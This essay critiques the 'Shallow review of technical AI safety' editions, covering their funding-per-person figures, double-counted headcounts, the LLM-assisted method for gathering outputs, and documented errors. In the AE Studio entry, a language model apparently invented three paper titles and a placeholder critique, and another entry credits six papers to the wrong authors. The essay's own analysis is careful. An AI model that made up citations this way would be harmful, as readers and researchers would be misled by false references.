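The reviewers did not calculate funding per person, but we can for the 2024 groups that have both a funding total and a fairly definite headcount. The last column shows the total divided by the headcount and then by two, because the totals cover two years.

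| Group or agenda | Funding, 2023-4 | FTEs | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood, control | $6,398,000 | 9 | $355,000 |
| EleutherAI, interpretability | $2,642,273 | 6 | $220,000 |
| FAR | $10,260,827 | 25 | $205,000 |
| Timaeus | $700,050 | 10+? | $35,000 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | $123,000 | 3 | $20,500 |
| Altair's group | $60,000 | 2 | $15,000 |

The highest result is more than twenty times the lowest. Much of this gap comes from how the figures were compiled, and some of the evidence for that is in the entries.

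The 6 people listed for EleutherAI are its interpretability team, but the funding is for the whole organisation. We know this because another 2024 entry, on detecting anomalies inside models, lists its funding as "some fraction of Eleuther's $2,642,273". The figure for the interpretability team must be lower than $220,000. FAR's total may cover more than research, since the organisation also holds workshops.

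At the bottom of the table, the problem is mostly that the estimates leave out some funding. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning-theoretic agenda, also had funding from ARIA, a British government research agency, for work on guaranteed-safe AI. The reviewers mention this funding in a footnote, but the $123,000 may well not include it. Altair's group was new, and his estimate of two people was for 2024 only. If the $60,000 was also for 2024 only, the result doubles to $30,000. For Timaeus, the calculation uses 10 people, and a higher number would reduce the result.

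Few people can work full time for $15,000 a year, so a result that low means either that the reviewers missed some of the group's money or that some of its members had other income. The table can't show what anyone earns, which groups are careful with money or which ones need more. A donor would have to ask the groups, starting with how long each grant was meant to last.

### Double counting and corrections

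The headcounts for different agendas can overlap. The 2024 edition names Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind under weak-to-strong generalization, his company's scalable oversight work and its general alignment team. The editions don't explain whether someone like Shah counts as one person in each entry or as a third of a person. In 2025 the entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same estimate, 30-60, so they probably count some of the same people.

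Readers found several errors in the numbers:

- **A grant that did not exist.** The 2023 edition credited a researcher working on interpretability with $68,000 from the funder Lightspeed. The researcher replied that they had received no grant at all and thought the reviewers might have confused them with someone else. Later copies of the post list the project without a sum.
- **The wrong funder.** Another researcher wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had not funded their work on optimisation, as the 2023 edition implied. They had cut their hours at MIRI to do it, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it several months afterwards.
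- **A duplicate row.** In the 2024 spreadsheet, a reader found one row for "Center for AI Safety" and another for "CAIS", with mostly the same data. If both contain the centre's $9,800,854, adding up the column counts it twice.

Only the people involved could have noticed the first two errors, so similar ones probably remain in entries that nobody involved checked, especially where the money went to an individual.

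### Other counts of the field

The most recent separate count is by Stephen McAleese, who co-wrote the 2024 edition and so is not a complete outsider. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents were working on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. This growth of about 26% a year is fairly close to the 20% that Arb Research gives for the field. He also estimated that about 500 people, up from 100 in 2022, were doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, which the shallow reviews leave out. His data for the non-technical group covered 45 organisations with 489 staff in total.

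McAleese counted people by organisation, which largely avoids counting someone again for each topic they work on, so his total of 600 is a useful check on the 2025 headcounts. The lower ends of those headcounts add up to more than 1,100 people, even without iterative alignment, which is nearly twice his figure for the whole technical field. Some of the gap may come from a difference in scope, because the shallow review includes many academics at universities that a list of safety organisations could miss. The rest is probably double counting. McAleese's figure is the better estimate of the size of the whole field, although it can't include most of the people who do iterative alignment.

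The reviewers also point readers to two narrower sources. The 2024 edition recommends a count of safety work at the leading AI companies by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The 2025 edition lists a review of AI safety funders by a contributor known as plex, who also commented on the draft. A list of funders is a better starting point for estimating funding than a list of agendas, because no one has to assign each grant to an agenda.

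## How were the names, outputs and critiques chosen, and what went wrong?

The names, outputs and critiques are the easiest parts of an entry to check, because readers can look up a person or follow a link. The reviewers chose them largely by hand in 2023 and 2024 and with help from language models in 2025. Known mistakes include misspelled names, papers credited to the wrong people and, in one 2025 entry, a critique that does not exist.

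### What "some names" means

The "some names" field lists a sample of people a reader could look up or write to. It doesn't rank them or state where they work, and the people listed don't necessarily work on the agenda full time. The field sometimes includes organisations too. The 2025 entry on AI control lists five organisations, followed by four researchers.

A missing name is weak evidence that someone has stopped working on a topic. The 2024 reviewers at first left out Steve Byrnes, though he had not left the field. In the 2025 review, Arb Research gives his work on the brain its own entry and also names him under the safety of reinforcement learning, where two of the 11 outputs are his.

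Being listed can also be weak evidence that someone works on an agenda. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) covers attempts to solve specific safety problems with simple tools for looking inside models. It lists ten names and three outputs, but only three of the ten people (Neel Nanda, Been Kim and Sam Marks) helped write any of them. The others include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. The reviewers probably copied the list from "other interpretability", a broader entry with 19 outputs.

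Elsewhere the names seem to come from the papers. The 2025 entry on synthetic data, which covers training models to behave well using AI-generated data, names eight people, all of whom wrote or co-wrote papers in its outputs list. Someone can therefore be named under an agenda after co-writing one relevant paper.

Spelling mistakes matter more in the names field than in the others, because people will search for these names. A researcher told the 2023 reviewers that their version of his name was "almost but not quite" right. In 2025 Arb Research spelled one researcher's name "Matthew Shingle" in a list of names and "Matthew Shinkle" in the outputs just below it.

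### How the reviewers found outputs

In 2023, Leech listed the work he knew of and asked anyone he had missed to come forward. Readers suggested several additions, including a project in Potsdam on AI that doesn't push its goals to extremes. The 2023 edition also doubted whether anyone was still doing much reverse engineering of neural networks. One researcher corrected this, replying that it made up most of the work by one group of trainees. By 2025 the reverse engineering entry had 33 outputs and an estimated 100-200 full-time staff.

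The 2024 reviewers searched more widely but still chose the outputs largely by hand. For 2025, *Methodology* describes a longer process:

1. The team saved links throughout the year and drafted a list of agendas, based on the 2024 edition and the first papers they had found.
2. When they had about 300 links, they wrote software to collect more and to download the pages.
3. A language model extracted details such as titles and authors, removed links that looked irrelevant, and assigned the rest to agendas.
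4. The reviewers went through the remaining links themselves and reclassified them.
5. They added many more links by hand.
6. They used language models again for some of the final formatting.

The reviewers also tried having a model reorganise the agendas to fit the papers, but the results "weren't very good". The search brought in some irrelevant material. For example, they had to filter out genetics papers, because "alignment" is also a term for matching up DNA sequences.

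Step 3 is the weakest part of the process for completeness. The reviewers acknowledge that the model's sorting had "systematic omissions", so they did a manual pass, but it covered only the links the model had kept. Setting the filter to remove links cautiously should have helped, but a relevant paper it removed could return only if somebody happened to add it by hand.

The process also favours work that is easy to describe. Arb Research wrote that the reviewers try to include early ideas but mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work ready to be written up as a paper. The reviewers focused on papers and blog posts and did not search private documents or chat groups, where new ideas often start.

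### What the number of links shows

The number of links rose from about 300 in 2024 to 800 in 2025, probably more because the authors searched harder than because the field grew. At their estimated growth rate of 20% a year, 300 links would have become 360. A better search or broader inclusion criteria must account for most of the other 440.

The counts for individual agendas have further problems. The 2025 entry on red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find weaknesses, has 57 outputs, the most of any agenda. But Arb Research lists two of them twice: a study of models acting as insider threats and a tool for auditing models. Another is a funder's list of research it wants to pay for. Some papers also count towards several entries. One Google DeepMind paper, on training models without rewarding long-term scheming, appears under the company's entry and two others.

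One commenter argued that the reviews should not exist at all, because their length fools people into thinking there has been a lot of progress. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* disagreed, but warned readers that the list was "an exercise in quantity" and that activity is not the same as progress. It also declined to comment on quality.

The warning is fair, but a reader who searches the page for one agenda may never see it, and every entry in the 2025 edition gives the number of outputs. That number could mislead readers about sparse coding, which tries to break down a model's internal activity into simple features that people can understand. Its 44 outputs make it one of the busiest agendas in the edition, but the entry's critiques include a report from a Google DeepMind team that got negative results with the main tool, the sparse autoencoder, and made research on it a lower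 priority. Some of the 44 outputs are also about the tool's limitations.

### How the reviewers found critiques

For the 2025 edition, the reviewers looked for critiques of a piece of work in LessWrong posts that linked to it and in papers that cited it on Google Scholar. They also ran their own searches and used Ahrefs, a commercial tool that tracks links between websites. According to *Methodology*, technical critiques are somewhat rare, and the review's coverage of them is "likely severely lacking". The reviewers generally left out criticism on social media.

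These methods work best for criticism that cites or links to a particular paper. They can miss an argument against an assumption that many agendas share, or a doubt that people discuss only in private. They also find less about small groups, since few people take the time to critique the work of two researchers. In the 2024 review, mechanistic interpretability, with more than a hundred people, had seven critiques, while the entry for Simplex, which names two people, listed critiques as "not found".

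Three more entries in the interpretability section of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* list critiques as "not found", and at least one of these is misleading. The entry for EleutherAI's interpretability team includes a paper on automatically interpreting features from sparse autoencoders, but the same edition lists five critiques under sparse coding, several of which apply to any work that relies on sparse autoencoders.

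A link in the critiques field isn't always a critique of the agenda, either. In the 2025 review, both critiques listed for reinforcement learning safety are also listed as outputs, and one is by Byrnes, who is on the entry's list of names. Another entry's only critique is a "nice summary of historical problem statements". Researchers criticise their own field, so the overlap can be reasonable, but the number of critiques doesn't show how controversial an agenda is.

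The clearest misclassification is of a comment by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The 2023 edition listed it as a critique of Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture. A reader pointed out that the comment was a summary, and that Soares had written in it that he was "simply attempting to regurgitate the idea". The 2024 edition listed it as a critique again. The error was easy to fix, since Soares's purpose was clear from the linked comment.

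The reviewers handled another dispute in 2024 better. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR, had criticised guaranteed-safe AI, and a contributor to the post wanted his criticism removed. The reviewers kept it and added a footnote. Gleave did criticise the agenda, and readers can judge whether he was right. If contributors could remove criticism they thought was mistaken, the critiques field would soon contain only objections that researchers don't mind.

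### The invented papers in the AE Studio entry

The most serious documented error is in the 2025 entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas and builds prototypes of them. It hopes to find "negative alignment taxes", meaning methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Soon after the review came out, a commenter writing for the company reported that none of the three titles in the outputs list existed:

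- "Learning Representations of Alignment"
- "Engineering Alignment: A Practical Framework for Prototyping 'Negative Tax' Solutions"
- "Self-Correction in Thought-Attractors: A Nudge Towards Alignment"

The links were correct and led to real work by the company, but with different titles. The entry's only critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", did not seem to exist, and its web address was a placeholder that contained the words "example critique". The commenter thought that a language model had made up all four titles and that reviewers had missed them, and did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

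The commenter's explanation is very likely right. All four titles sound plausible to anyone who has read the entry's theory of change, and a model could have written them from that alone. The false output titles could have come from the step where a model extracted details from pages. The critique is harder to explain because there was no page to extract it from. Either a model did more than the method notes describe, or somebody left a made-up example in the file.

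Arb Research has since corrected the entry. It now lists the three papers that the commenter named, on honesty in AI agents, the mechanics of language models, and models' reports of subjective experience. The critiques field is blank. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, the version on the review's website, listed the same three papers and no critique by February 2026. In 2024 the reviewers would probably have written "not found", which would have shown that they had looked for critiques.

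The authors did not reply to this complaint in the comment thread. The method notes don't mention the error or any check of the other entries for similar ones. When a reader asked how much of the post was written with AI assistance, Gavenčiak replied, "The review was written entirely by us," and pointed to the method notes for how the authors had used language models. According to those notes, the models did "one simple task at a time", and the results were "closely watched and reviewed".

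Gavenčiak's statement may well be true of the summaries and theories of change, but it can't be true of the four titles unless a person invented them. The claim about close review is harder to defend, because the entry had only four links and opening them would have taken a couple of minutes. Nobody on the team seems to have done so before publication, and the outside readers who checked the draft also missed the mistake.

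### Papers credited to the wrong authors

The AE Studio entry was not the only one with false details. In the entry on synthetic data, six of the eight papers have the wrong authors. What seems to be an earlier version of the post by Arb Research credits the same six papers to different people:

| Paper | First author in the post | First author in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| *Inoculation Prompting* | Said Boulite | Nevan Wichers |
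| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* | Haotian Jiang | Jiaxin Wen |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Fabienne Chouraqui | Vishakh Padmakumar |
| *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* | Yulei Liao | Benjamin Newman |
| *LongSafety* | Mansour Sharabiani | Mianqiu Huang |
| *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* | Zhun Mou | Rylan Schaeffer |

The earlier version is almost certainly right. Other entries in the published post credit the first two papers to Wichers and Wen, and the synthetic data entry still lists all six people in the last column among its names. The wrong authors were therefore probably added late, perhaps when software filled in the details or formatted the lists. This error differs from AE Studio's because the titles are real and only the credits are false.

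Unlike the AE Studio entry, this one still has its errors. AE Studio's staff had an obvious reason to read an entry about their own company, but these six papers come from different groups, whose members may not know the entry exists. Since most 2025 entries don't belong to a single team, many have nobody who would think of them as their own and check them.
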